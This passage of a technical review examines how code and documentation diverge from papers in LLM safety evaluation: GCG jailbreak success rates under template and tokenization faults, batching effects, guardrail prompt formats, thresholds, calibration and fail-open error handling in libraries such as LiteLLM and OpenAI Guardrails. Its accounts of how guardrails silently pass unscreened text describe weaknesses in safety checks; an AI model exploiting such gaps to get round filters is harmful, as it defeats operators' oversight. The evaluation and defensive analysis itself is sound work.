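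Some of the differences may be noise. With 100 requests, the 95 percent margin around a rate of 77 percent is about 8 points either way. If the runs were independent, neither the 8-point effect of the template nor the 6-point effect of 8-bit weights would be statistically significant. A request-by-request comparison might be more precise, since every run used the same requests, but Beyer and colleagues don't report one. They also describe the 8-bit model's rate as 14 percent lower, but that is relative to the Hugging Face run, which differs in template as well as number format. In their table they list the strict filter for the 85 percent run, but in the text they describe that run as using the original filter.

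The drop to 47 percent without a system message is much too large to be chance, and few people would question it because it makes the model look safer. A researcher who included the system message for one model but not another could easily rank them in the wrong order. No single rule works for every model. In a separate experiment on Llama 2, Beyer and colleagues left the system message out because that was the recommended set-up.

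Templates matter for ordinary fine-tuning too. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama models on school mathematics problems and tested them with several templates. Safety fell with every template, but chat templates were generally safer than plain-text ones. One strategy in the paper deliberately leaves out a safety prompt during fine-tuning and adds it at test time, so a mismatch between training and use isn't always a mistake.

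### A missing space

The Llama 2 experiment isolated the effect of one token, which represents a space and begins each of Llama-2-7b-chat's answers. GCG compares the model's predictions with an expected opening. The tokenizer doesn't add the space token to that opening, even with the correct template, so the programmer has to insert it. Without it, much of the attack's optimization goes toward stopping the model from starting with the space token, which it nearly always produces first.

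After 250 steps, the attack succeeded on 91 percent of the 100 requests with the token in place and 63 percent without it. Beyer and colleagues call this a 28 percent reduction, meaning 28 percentage points. Sampling noise can't explain a gap that large. The faulty code departs from the method it is supposed to implement and makes the model look more resistant than it is.

Reading the outputs would not reveal the fault, because converting tokens back to text usually removes the space. Beyer and colleagues advise developers to compare the expected and actual answers as tokens.

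### Tokens that no user could send

Attacks that edit tokens directly can produce the opposite error. Users of a hosted chat service can send only text, and a tokenizer never produces certain token sequences from text. For example, if it always merges "news" and "paper" when they are adjacent, no text will produce those two tokens side by side. Users can't carry out an attack that succeeds only with such a sequence.

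Attack programs convert each candidate token sequence to text and back, and reject it if the tokens change. Earlier programs checked only the string the attack added. *AdversariaLLM* points out that the start of this string can merge with the end of the request, and its end can merge with the template text that follows. The paper's check tokenizes the whole conversation at once, so it catches both kinds of merge.

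The developers compared the two checks on 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates in total. The new check rejected 56.4 percent of candidates and the old one 54.7 percent. The difference affected 94 percent of the runs, and in some cases up to 15 percent of the candidates that had passed the old check were impossible to send. The average difference was only about four candidates in a run of 250, so the 94 percent figure shows how common the fault is but is a poor measure of its effect on results. In the six-way comparison by Beyer and colleagues, replacing the nanoGCG filter with a stricter one that also checks for these merges lowered the attack success rate only from 78 to 77 percent.

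A rare error can therefore affect results far more than a common one, and their effects can partly cancel out. Impossible sequences raise the measured success rate, while misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-turn tokens can lower it. AdversariaLLM reports that correcting several tokenization faults together raised attack success by up to 28 percent on some models. Its example is GCG on Llama 2, the same attack and model as in the whitespace experiment, and its corrections include the whitespace fix. Tim Beyer worked on both papers. The two figures of 28 are probably mostly the same finding, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

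### Answers that change in a batch

Researchers usually run many prompts at once to save time. The code adds padding tokens to the shorter prompts and masks them so that the model ignores them. Under greedy generation, where the model always picks the most probable next token, a prompt should get the same answer in a batch as it gets alone.

*AdversariaLLM* reports that Llama 3.1 8B's batched outputs of 256 tokens matched its single-prompt outputs only 19 percent of the time with the standard generation function in Transformers. With the replacement function in the paper's toolbox, they matched 71 percent of the time. Batching normally causes small rounding differences, but according to the paper, these deviations are much larger than rounding would explain.

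A second measurement counts how many tokens a batched answer shares with the single-prompt answer before the two diverge.

| Model | Standard function | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B R2D2 | 0.45 | 109.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.50 | 52.85 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.05 | 40.95 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.30 | 52.15 |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.70 | 30.15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 54.50 | 45.55 |

R2D2 is a model trained to resist attacks. With the standard function, its batched answers usually diverged from its unbatched ones at the first token, so anyone who tested it in batches was judging different answers from those a single user would get. Phi-3-mini's answers diverged sooner with the replacement function, so the replacement isn't better for every model.

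These figures should be read with caution. If 71 percent of Llama 3.1's outputs had matched for all 256 tokens, the average in the table would be at least 182, not 53, unless many answers ended early. The paper's summary figure is a 2.12-fold improvement, but the averages it lists give a factor of 2.5. The paper also doesn't show how often the judge's verdict changed, and a refusal can change in wording and still be a refusal. Even so, a safety paper that reports greedy generation without mentioning batching may omit a step that alters most of the answers.

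### The prompt a guardrail expects

Guardrails built from language models usually have a second template inside the chat template's user turn. It contains a fixed instruction, a list of harm categories, the conversation to judge and the required answer format. A guardrail learns its task from examples in this form, so changing the wording changes T even if the special tokens are right.

For Llama Guard 3, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies the capitalized names "User" and "Agent", and notes that this differs from Llama 3.1's format. The prompt must omit the assistant's reply when the guardrail judges a user's message, and include both when it judges a reply. Only the last message from the chosen speaker is assessed, whereas Meta's prompt for the first Llama Guard covered all of that speaker's messages in the conversation and used different control tokens. An operator who installs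 the newer checkpoint but keeps the older prompt is therefore requesting a different assessment, in a format the model may not be designed for.

The template and the worked example in Meta's documentation differ, which makes the documentation hard to copy exactly. The example omits the "to" in the template's "according to our safety policy". It also refers to the last "Agent message", where the filled-in template refers to the last "Agent", and some of the spacing differs. Meta doesn't report whether any of these differences changes verdicts.

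A larger error affected the official example code for Llama Guard 2. MarktHart, in *Given example code results in S1*, reported that the example wrongly returned "S1", the code for violent crimes. Meta's maintainers reproduced the error and traced it to the way the Hugging Face example built the prompt; Meta's own example worked. A correction followed on 19 April 2024, probably pcuenq's change in *template-format*, which replaced one line of the chat template. The released code had differed from the intended method, and this produced the false positive. MarktHart also found that the faulty example correctly returned "safe" in the float16 number format, so a test in that format alone would have missed the error.

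In another case, the cause remains unknown. A user of the image-reading version of Llama Guard 3 reports in *Cannot produce correct output for images Llama Guard 3 11B vision* that the model labeled certain images "unsafe" on a local machine but always answered "safe" on TGI, Hugging Face's serving program, even with identical prompts. One person guessed in reply that TGI lacked special code for this model's images. If so, the guardrail's verdicts looked normal but were based on only part of its input.

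### What libraries send

Mozilla.ai makes its changes to guardrail prompts unusually easy to inspect. Its *Prompt & Content Catalog* shows the default prompt for each guardrail in the any-guardrail library, often beside the version that the guardrail's authors published. The catalog labels two of the 13 defaults, those for WildGuard and Flow Judge, as the authors' own and the other 11 as "adapted".

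Some adaptations are tiny. The default prompt for GLIDER, a model that grades answers, adds a "be" that was missing from the original. The default prompt for ShieldGemma drops an asterisk before the policy and a line of equals signs after it. These edits make the prompts tidier, but if a model was trained on the original wording and formatting, the edited prompt differs slightly from what it was trained on. Nobody appears to have measured whether this matters.

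The change to PolyGuard is more substantial. The original prompt asks the model to identify violations of a safety policy "with the below categories" and lists 14. The library's default keeps that phrase but omits the list. PolyGuard may still name the right categories if it memorised them during training. In mozilla.ai's own tests, on the page *PolyGuard*, the wrapper wrongly flagged 73 percent of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench but only 1.6 percent of those from XSTest. The OR-Bench figure isn't evidence against the shortened prompt, because mozilla.ai gives no results for the original prompt on the same data. OR-Bench consists of prompts that look harmful, and PolyGuard might flag many of them even with the original prompt.

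Users can restore the missing list by supplying their own prompt, but they can't select the authors' version by name. According to *Prompts*, the library stores these versions only for reference and raises an error if someone tries to run one. The catalog documents the change, but users may overlook it.

Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard* has a similar problem with its category list. It lists 14 categories, the last of which is abuse of code interpreters. The page's licence information indicates that the default checkpoint is the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version. Meta says it did not optimise this checkpoint for the fourteenth category and recommends the 8-billion-parameter version instead. As with Prompt Guard 2, the limit appears in Meta's documentation but not on the wrapper's page.

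According to the same page, the wrapper doesn't append a marker for the assistant's turn, whereas Meta's published prompt ends with one. This may be harmless, because the template stored with the checkpoint may already add the marker. An operator can check by printing the last few tokens that reach the model.

### Changing definitions and settings

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt used to train IBM's model of the same name. The researchers inserted a definition of the risk into each prompt and trained the model to answer "Yes" or "No". For general harm, the definition was that the user's message is "universally harmful". The Go package *guardian* (pkg.go.dev, 2026) builds prompts for Granite Guardian with its own definition, which covers messages that are "harmful, offensive, or inappropriate", including content that people generally consider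 unacceptable at work or in public.

A rude joke could fit the second definition without fitting the first, so the package probably flags more text. The package contradicts the paper here, though no one has published a measurement of the effect. IBM has also changed its own wording, and the definition that any-guardrail copies from IBM for version 4.1 refers to physical, psychological, financial or societal damage. A programmer has to match the definition to the checkpoint as well as to the product name.

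The setting that selects a category has also changed, from "risk_name" in NVIDIA's example for version 3.0 to "criteria_id" in IBM's current example. Templates often ignore settings they don't recognise. If this one does, old code meant to check for jailbreaks could silently check for something else when run with a new checkpoint. Testing one clear jailbreak and one harmful request that isn't a jailbreak would help to show which category is active.

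On Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, an operator sets the category by typing a word such as "profanity" or "violence" in the system message, according to IBM's *Granite guardian models*. General harm is the default. In most chat software, the same field contains something like "You are a helpful assistant". HiveTraceGuard-Pro silently drops a system message, as described earlier, and one hosted version of Llama Guard 3 rejects it. In *Meta-Llama-Guard-3-8B doesn't work via API*, qdrddr reported getting an error every time from that service, and a reply explained that the model didn't support system prompts there. From the error, qdrddr could tell that the guardrail was not working.

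Failures with custom categories are harder to diagnose. Meta lets operators write their own categories, and a user reports in *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs* that the model kept answering "safe" when a conversation about savings accounts clearly broke the user's rule. The prompt might be wrong, or the model might not have learned to apply unfamiliar rules. Correcting the template would help only in the first case.

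### Text cleaning

Text cleaning can cause the same kind of mismatch before the template is applied. Lowercasing turns "AIDS" into "aids", which removes a distinction that a guardrail for medical advice might need. Unicode can represent "é" as either one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen but can produce different tokens unless Unicode normalisation first converts them to a single form.

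A guardrail can work well with or without cleaning steps such as lowercasing, as long as training and use match. If only the training code lowercased text, capitalised words reach the model as tokens it was rarely or never trained on. Lowercasing only in the released code removes information that the model learned to use. Either mismatch could raise or lower the score.

The order of the steps also matters, because cleaning text after the template is applied changes the guardrail's instructions as well as the conversation. Lowercasing a finished Llama Guard prompt, for example, would remove the capitals that Meta specifies in "User" and "Agent". Removing HTML tags could do more damage. The prompt marks the start and end of its category list with labels in angle brackets, which Meta explains are ordinary text, not special tokens. A cleaning program could mistake these labels for HTML and delete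 them.

Published measurements of such mismatches in guardrails are hard to find, so their practical importance is uncertain. Operators can check for mismatches by running the same accented, capitalised and multi-line text through the authors' example and their own system, then comparing the token IDs passed to the model. If the IDs differ, they can score a labelled test set both ways to see whether the difference changes any verdicts.

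## From scores to verdicts: thresholds and decision rules

Even when the model receives the right tokens, the paper and the code can still differ in the score s and the threshold τ. Two operators can therefore run the same checkpoint on the same text, get identical model outputs, and reach opposite verdicts.

### From raw scores to a probability

A generative guardrail is a language model that answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The HiveTraceGuard-Pro formula, which turns the raw scores for the two words into a probability, is more often written with u as the raw score for "unsafe" and v as the raw score for "safe":

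p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^v)

With u = 3.0 and v = 1.6, the result is 0.80. The formula ignores every token except the two labels.

Much guardrail code never computes this number and just reads the word the model generates as its answer. If the model always picks the more probable of two labels, this is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 that the operator can't change.

The equivalence does not hold with three labels. Suppose a guardrail gives "safe" a probability of 0.40, "controversial" 0.35 and "unsafe" 0.25. It generates the word "safe", although the other two labels have a combined probability of 0.60.

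With random sampling, the same score can also produce different verdicts. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested guardrails that write out their reasoning before the verdict. They sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6, which favours probable tokens without always choosing the top one, and averaged F1 over four runs. At that temperature, a plain two-label guardrail would label a text with p(unsafe) = 0.80 "unsafe" about 91 percent of the time and pass it otherwise. The standard deviation of F1 between runs was typically below 0.005 on the safety benchmarks, but F1 can stay stable even when verdicts on individual texts change.

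Programmers also have to decide which tokens count as a label. For Granite Guardian, Padhi and colleagues add up the probabilities of all likely tokens containing "yes" or "no", ignoring capitals and spaces. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 0.30, "yes" 0.25 and "No" 0.40. Code that looks only for the capitalised words computes 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 and passes the text, while code that adds the variants computes 0.55 / 0.95 = 0.58 and flags it. Read literally, the rule would also count "not" and "know" as "no", though a model trained to answer "Yes" or "No" should rarely give those much probability.

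Google's paper *ShieldGemma* (2024) has a formula with two adjustable numbers, T and α:

p(violation) = (e^(a/T) + α) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T) + 2α)

Here a and b are the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Raising T or α pulls the result towards 0.5 but never past it, so these settings can change a verdict only if the threshold is not 0.5. Google used T = 1 and α = 0 for its results, which gives the simple two-token formula.

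### Figures without a threshold

Suppose 10,000 prompts reach a guardrail and 100 of them are unsafe. The operator is choosing between two thresholds from the same paper's curve.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 4% |
| Unsafe prompts caught | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 99 of 9,900 | 396 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 41% | 19% |
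| F1 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| F1 if half the prompts were unsafe | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The lower threshold catches 20 more unsafe prompts and produces 297 more false alarms. Which threshold is better depends on the harm a missed prompt can do and on what happens to a flagged one. Accuracy doesn't help with this choice, because a guardrail that passed every prompt would classify about 99 percent of them correctly, more than either threshold does.

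The lower threshold's results are close to those of a real guardrail. The smaller model in *HaloGuard 1.0* has an average false-positive rate of 4.3 percent and a false-negative rate of 9.5 percent, which would mean about 90 catches and 426 false alarms here.

Papers often report measures that don't correspond to any single threshold. To compute the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), the evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall and measures the area under the curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of unsafe texts in the test set. AUROC, the measure in Ronchetti's audit, also describes ranking but doesn't depend on that share. An operator can't tell from either measure how many texts the released code will block.

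For optimal F1, the evaluator tries every threshold on the test data and reports the highest value of

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This figure comes from one threshold, but the evaluator chose that threshold using the correct answers. The figure also depends heavily on the mix of safe and unsafe texts. In the invented example, the higher threshold gives the better F1 on realistic traffic, while the lower one does on a balanced test set. Nearly balanced test sets are common. For example, Meta drew its first Llama Guard test set at random from a collection in which 48 percent of the prompts were unsafe.

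The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) averages over all false-positive rates, including many that no operator would accept. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is more useful for operators. The evaluator finds the threshold at which, say, 1 percent of harmless texts are flagged, and reports the share of unsafe texts that score at or above it. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* reports similar AUROCs on English prompts for the first Prompt Guard (0.987) and the larger version 2 model (0.998), but at a 1 percent false-positive rate, recall was 21.2 percent for the first and 97.5 percent for the second.

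### The rules in released guardrails

The table compares the measures that developers report with the rules that users receive.

| Guardrail | Reported measure | Rule supplied to users |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | AUPRC in the main results | Generated word; the paper also explains how to get a score |
| Llama Guard 4 | Recall, false-positive rate, F1 | Generated word |
| ShieldGemma | Optimal F1 and AUPRC | Probability of "Yes", with no threshold from Google |
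| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Area under the curve; recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Label with the larger raw score in the model card's code |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | F1 and AUROC | Probability from "Yes" and "No" tokens; no F1 threshold in the paper |

Meta's 2023 paper *Llama Guard*, by Inan and colleagues, reports an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.945 for prompts on Meta's own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations. Precision, recall and F1 are in an appendix. The paper explains that the probability of the first generated token can serve as a score. This works because "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in that model's tokenizer. If another tokenizer split "unsafe" in two, the same code would score only part of the word. None of this contradicts the paper, but anyone who uses only the generated word gets the precision and recall at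 one point on the curve, and these can't be worked out from the AUPRC.

For Llama Guard 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes only the generated answer, which is "safe" or "unsafe" with a list of violated categories. NVIDIA's page for the model reports 69 percent recall, an 11 percent false-positive rate and 61 percent F1 for English responses in an in-house test. These figures are easier to apply than an area under a curve. They imply that about 16 percent of the test responses were unsafe and about 55 percent of the flags were correct. If only 1 percent of an operator's responses were unsafe, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, about 6 percent of flags would be correct.

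The model card for Llama Prompt Guard 2 omits the threshold behind its 97.5 percent recall. Its sample code picks the label with the larger of two raw scores, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5, but readers can't tell from the card whether that flags 1 percent of harmless prompts or some other share. Meta writes in its developer documentation that the models "output only labels", but an example there prints scores of 0.001 and 1.000.

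Mozilla.ai tested the guardrail with its built-in rule. According to the page *Prompt Guard 2*, the guardrail caught 97.3 percent of the attacks in the Gandalf dataset and wrongly flagged 3.2 percent of the harmless prompts in the NotInject dataset, but its F1 on a dataset from the company deepset was only 0.24. That low score may come from a difference in how attacks are defined rather than from the threshold. Meta designed the model to flag only explicit attempts to override instructions, so a dataset with a broader definition of an attack would count many of its "benign" verdicts as misses.

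Some releases have a middle category between safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from Alibaba's Qwen team, labels texts "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Its strict mode treats controversial texts as unsafe, and its loose mode treats them as safe. An operator who relies on the recall reported for strict mode but blocks only texts labelled "unsafe" will catch fewer harmful texts than that figure suggests.

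LlamaFirewall, Meta's framework for combining scanners, also has three outcomes, which Meta's *Prompt Guard Scanner Tutorial* lists as allow, block and a request for human review. An operator without reviewers has to decide in advance how to handle those requests. In the sample output in Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, the blocked message has a score of 0.95, and the allowed one has a score of 0.0 with the reason "default". If that zero is a placeholder instead of the classifier's score, an operator can't tell from the log which allowed messages came close to the threshold.

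### Two F1 scores for ShieldGemma

ShieldGemma's reported F1 scores vary widely between publications. The table compares the scores in Google's paper with those from Padhi and colleagues, who tested ShieldGemma against Granite Guardian.

| Guardrail | Test set | F1 in Google's paper | F1 in Padhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | OpenAI Moderation | 0.812 | 0.245 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | ToxicChat | 0.704 | 0.181 |
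| ShieldGemma 27B | OpenAI Moderation | 0.805 | 0.227 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | ToxicChat | 0.729 | 0.177 |
| First Llama Guard | OpenAI Moderation | 0.758 | 0.755 |
| First Llama Guard | ToxicChat | 0.616 | 0.596 |

Google reports optimal F1, while Padhi and colleagues don't state a threshold. If they used 0.5, that would explain part of the gap. On ToxicChat, they report almost the same AUROC for ShieldGemma 27B and Llama Guard 2 (0.880 and 0.876) but different F1 scores (0.177 and 0.472). The two models rank texts about equally well as measured by AUROC, so a badly placed threshold is a likely reason for ShieldGemma's lower F1.

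The threshold can't explain the whole disagreement between the two papers, because they also disagree on measures that don't use one. On the OpenAI data, Google finds that every ShieldGemma model has a higher AUPRC than the first Llama Guard, while Padhi and colleagues find that every ShieldGemma model has a much lower AUROC than Llama Guard. The set-ups probably differed in some other way. Google replaced its own policies with the dataset's definitions, presented each text as a model's response to an empty prompt, and took the highest probability across all the harm categories. A researcher who changed any of these steps could get a different ranking.

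Google's comparison has its own bias. The paper reports that ShieldGemma 9B beats WildGuard by 4.3 points of F1, averaged over these two datasets, but Google chose ShieldGemma's threshold using the test labels. WildGuard gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it had no threshold to adjust. In the *Llama Guard* paper, Meta gave this kind of help to a competitor, Microsoft's Azure service. The service returns a severity from 0 to 6, and Meta tried each cut-off from 1 to 6 and kept the best one for each dataset.

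Neither the paper nor the model card, Google's *Model Page*, gives the threshold that produced the optimal F1, so this is a paper omission. Users who want a verdict have to get a threshold elsewhere. mozilla.ai's wrapper uses 0.5 by default, according to its documentation page *ShieldGemma*. The wrapper's source code computes the score exactly as Google did for its results, but for one policy at a time. To reproduce Google's rule, a user has to run the guardrail once per policy and take the highest score. Each additional policy adds another chance of a false alarm, as does each additional piece of a long text.

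### Whether a score of 0.8 means 80 percent

A guardrail is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Confidence here means the probability the model gives to the label it chose, so a text with p(unsafe) = 0.1 counts as a "safe" prediction with 90 percent confidence.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then computes

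ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a guardrail makes 800 predictions with 95 percent confidence, of which 80 percent are right, and 200 with 60 percent confidence, of which 60 percent are right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 percent.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guardrail models on 12 datasets, and describes anything above 10 percent as poor. For prompt classification, WildGuard had the lowest average ECE, at 14.4 percent, and the first Llama Guard had the highest, at 28.5 percent. For response classification, the averages ranged from 11.4 to 28.0 percent.

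The averages hide large differences between datasets. Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0 percent on the OpenAI moderation data and 68.1 percent on harmful requests from HarmBench. WildGuard's was 33.8 percent on the OpenAI data and 6.3 percent on the HarmBench requests. A classifier with a high F1 can still be poorly calibrated. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 percent and an ECE of 34.9 percent.

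The errors were mostly overconfidence. On WildGuard's test prompts, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90 percent. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore change few verdicts, and an operator who wants a very different balance of errors may have to set it close to 0 or 1. The model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, for one person's fine-tuned version of Meta's guardrail, gives a threshold of 0.9808, which a settings menu that rounds to one decimal place couldn't represent.

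Liu and colleagues also tried to repair calibration after training. In temperature scaling, the code divides both raw scores by a number T before computing the probability. This leaves verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged but can change verdicts at other thresholds. With T = 2, a former score of 0.90 becomes 0.75, so an operator who keeps a threshold of 0.90 will flag fewer texts. In these tests, the method lowered average ECE on prompts from 14.4 to 14.0 percent for WildGuard and from 28.5 to 26.3 percent for Llama Guard.

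Contextual calibration corrects for a model's preference for one label when there is nothing to judge. The code sends a blank message and divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for the blank message. This improved calibration for most models when they classified prompts, but raised WildGuard's average ECE to 24.1 percent. WildGuard gives a blank message a 99.5 percent probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. A prompt then gets an "unsafe" verdict if its original score was at least 0.005, instead of the usual 0.5, so an operator who added this step to improve calibration would also change what the guardrail blocks. The lower threshold would explain why WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero on two sets of harmful requests and rose to 58.7 percent on the OpenAI data.

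### Thresholds on new data

If the proportion of unsafe texts changes but nothing else about the texts does, recall and the false-positive rate at a given threshold stay the same. Precision changes, as in the table of 10,000 prompts, and so does the probability that a text with a given score is unsafe. On a test set that is half unsafe, a calibrated p(unsafe) of 0.8 means odds of four to one that the text is unsafe. In traffic where 1 percent is unsafe, the odds for the same score are 99 times lower, and the probability is about 4 percent. A guardrail can therefore be perfectly calibrated on a benchmark and badly calibrated in use, even if its code is correct.

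In practice, the texts also change, which can shift recall and the false-positive rate too. Liu and colleagues grouped responses to jailbreak prompts by the model that wrote them. Llama Guard 3's ECE ranged from 17.1 percent on Qwen's responses to 36.5 percent on Koala's, and WildGuard's ranged from 9.2 to 37.3 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that guardrails trained on one model's responses generalise less well to other models' responses.

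This evidence about thresholds is indirect because Liu and colleagues measured calibration, and a guardrail with poor calibration can still keep a steady false-positive rate. A direct test would involve setting a threshold for a 1 percent false-positive rate on one dataset, then measuring the rate on others at the same threshold. Mozilla.ai's measurement of 3.2 percent for Prompt Guard 2 is close to such a test, but Mozilla.ai used the built-in rule instead of the threshold behind Meta's 1 percent figure.

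### Leaving the choice to users

Developers can reply that users are supposed to set the threshold. Google recommends this in the *ShieldGemma* paper, warning that the models may be too conservative for some uses. This is reasonable because a homework assistant for children and a research tool for police analysts need different settings. Fixed thresholds have their own problems. Stable Diffusion's image safety filter, for example, came with hard-coded thresholds and little documentation.

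To choose a threshold sensibly, a user needs a numerical score, the recall and false-positive rate at several thresholds, a description of the test data, and the threshold behind any headline figure. Google supplies the score and the test results but not the error rates at particular thresholds. The model card for the fine-tuned Prompt Guard is better in one respect, since it gives the threshold, 0.9808, and the reason for choosing it, which was to keep false positives at or below 2 percent on development data.

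Cloudflare offers more guidance on its hosted detector. According to Cloudflare's *Prompt injection*, scores below 20 indicate a high likelihood of an attack, and blocking scores below 30 is a good balance for most applications. Cloudflare describes these bands only in words, so users still don't know how many harmless prompts each setting would block. Low scores also mean high risk, the reverse of most guardrails, so code that blocks high scores would block ordinary prompts and let attacks through without showing an error.

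Users can fill part of the gap themselves. To aim for a 1 percent false-positive rate, they can score 1,000 harmless texts from their own traffic and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. With a sample of that size, the true rate will probably be between about 0.5 and 2 percent. They don't need harmful examples, but someone has to check that the texts are harmless.

Measuring recall takes much more labelling. Estimating a recall of about 70 percent to within 10 points takes roughly 80 unsafe texts. If 1 percent of traffic is unsafe, people would have to label about 8,000 randomly chosen texts to find them. Developers already have labelled test sets and could publish error rates at ten thresholds with little extra work. Those error rates would not help anyone running Llama Guard through mozilla.ai's wrapper, because the wrapper returns no score.

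## Errors, defaults and checks that never run

When a guardrail produces no score, its threshold has no effect, and a failure rule determines what happens to the text. That rule is often a single line of code that papers rarely mention. An operator who looks only at verdicts may be unable to tell a text that the guardrail classified as harmless from one it never scored.

### One line of error handling

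Much of the code around guardrails has roughly this shape:

```
try:
    flagged = guardrail.check(text)
except Exception:
    write_to_log("check failed")
    flagged = False
if flagged:
    block(text)
```

If the check raises an error, the lines under "except" write a log entry and set "flagged" to False. The text then goes through, so this guardrail fails open. Setting "flagged" to True instead would make it fail closed. A benchmark run without errors would give the same result for both versions.

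In August 2025, Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building AI applications, contained code that caught any error from CodeShield, a scanner for insecure code, and returned an unflagged result. This behavior was added in a code change titled *error handling for scan result failure*. According to a comment in the code, it was meant to avoid blocking legitimate requests. The result included the error message in a separate field, but a developer who read only the "flagged" field would miss it. Before the change, the code had no handler for these errors, so a scanner error would probably have ended the whole request.

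OpenAI Guardrails, a library that adds checks to OpenAI's API, follows the same rule by default. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a guardrail that fails to execute returns "tripwire_triggered=False", the same value it returns when it finds no violation. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe" and the stricter alternative, which raises an error, "fail-secure". The term "fail-safe" is easy to misread here, because in other branches of engineering a fail-safe machine enters its least dangerous state when it breaks.

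OpenAI's example of a failure is an invalid model name. A wrong name would affect every request, whereas a time-out may affect only one, so a single typo could switch off a guardrail until somebody noticed. The documentation states this limit, but users can easily overlook it. A library from the security company Mend has the same setting and default, but its results also include an "execution_failed" field, which a program can use to separate unjudged texts from harmless ones.

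### The case for each rule

Failing open keeps a service running when its guardrail breaks, while failing closed keeps unscreened text from reaching the model or the user. The lower threshold from the previous section had a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 4 percent on 10,000 prompts, 100 of them unsafe. If the check fails on a random 1 percent of those prompts, it fails on about one unsafe prompt and 99 harmless ones. Failing open then misses, on average, 0.9 unsafe prompts that a working guardrail would have caught. Failing closed prevents those misses but refuses about 95 harmless prompts that a working guardrail would have passed, or about 106 for each miss prevented.

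Many operators of a homework assistant would refuse that trade, while the operator of an agent that can make payments might accept it. But failures are rarely random, so a 1 percent failure rate over a month could be a single seven-hour outage, during which a guardrail that fails open checks nothing and one that fails closed blocks everybody. If errors are more common on harmful texts than on harmless ones, failing open also lets through more harmful texts than estimated.

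Penserai, whose software checks automated actions before they run, gives a different reason for failing closed, which is that operators who turn on a content check expect an action to stop if the check didn't run. This is a persuasive reason to make failing closed the default, since the people most likely to keep a default are those who never thought about errors. Penserai's software also counts errors whether it fails open or closed, so an operator who chooses to fail open can still see how often errors happen.

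LiteLLM passes requests to many model providers and lets operators attach guardrails from other companies. Its documentation for one guardrail recommends failing open, which means letting requests through when the guardrail fails, where continuity of service is critical. But LiteLLM's pages *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, *Vigil Guard* and *PANW Prisma AIRS*, along with instructions from Fiddler, another guardrail provider, show that the defaults vary between guardrails.

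| Guardrail attached to LiteLLM | What fails | Default result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan Cygnal | Any error, time-out or unusable score | Request proceeds | fail_open |
| Vigil Guard | Connection to the guardrail | Request fails | unreachable_fallback |
| Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS | Connection to the guardrail | Request fails | fallback_on_error |
| Fiddler | Connection to the guardrail | Request fails | unreachable_fallback |
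| Fiddler | A check inside the guardrail | Request proceeds | failure_mode |

An operator who replaces Prisma AIRS with Cygnal and keeps the defaults changes from failing closed to failing open. Someone who tests Fiddler by disconnecting it will see requests fail and may conclude that it always fails closed, although it lets text through after an internal time-out. By default, LiteLLM waits 10 seconds for Prisma AIRS and 30 for Cygnal. A shorter limit shortens the wait for users but makes more slow checks fail.

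Setting the failure rule explicitly doesn't always help. Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept the "fail_on_error" setting but silently ignore it. In those versions, the program might not follow the failure rule in the operator's configuration file.

The choice can also differ by type of error. Prisma AIRS always blocks on configuration errors, even if the operator has chosen to fail open when the service is unavailable. This is sensible because network faults are usually temporary, while a wrong setting remains until someone corrects it. Retrying is another option for temporary faults. In version 0.24.0 of NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA added a connection to F5's guardrails that lets operators configure retries.

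According to an October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the hosted Azure OpenAI Service completes requests without filtering when its filter is down or too slow. The service still returns the normal success code, 200, and the reply ends with the usual "stop" or "length" marker. Only an error object elsewhere in the response shows that the text was not filtered, so an application that displays the reply without checking for this object fails open.

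### Answers the code cannot read

A guardrail can also respond on time with something that the code doesn't understand. Two rules for reading a generated verdict look almost equivalent:

```
flagged = ("unsafe" in answer)
flagged = (answer != "safe")
```

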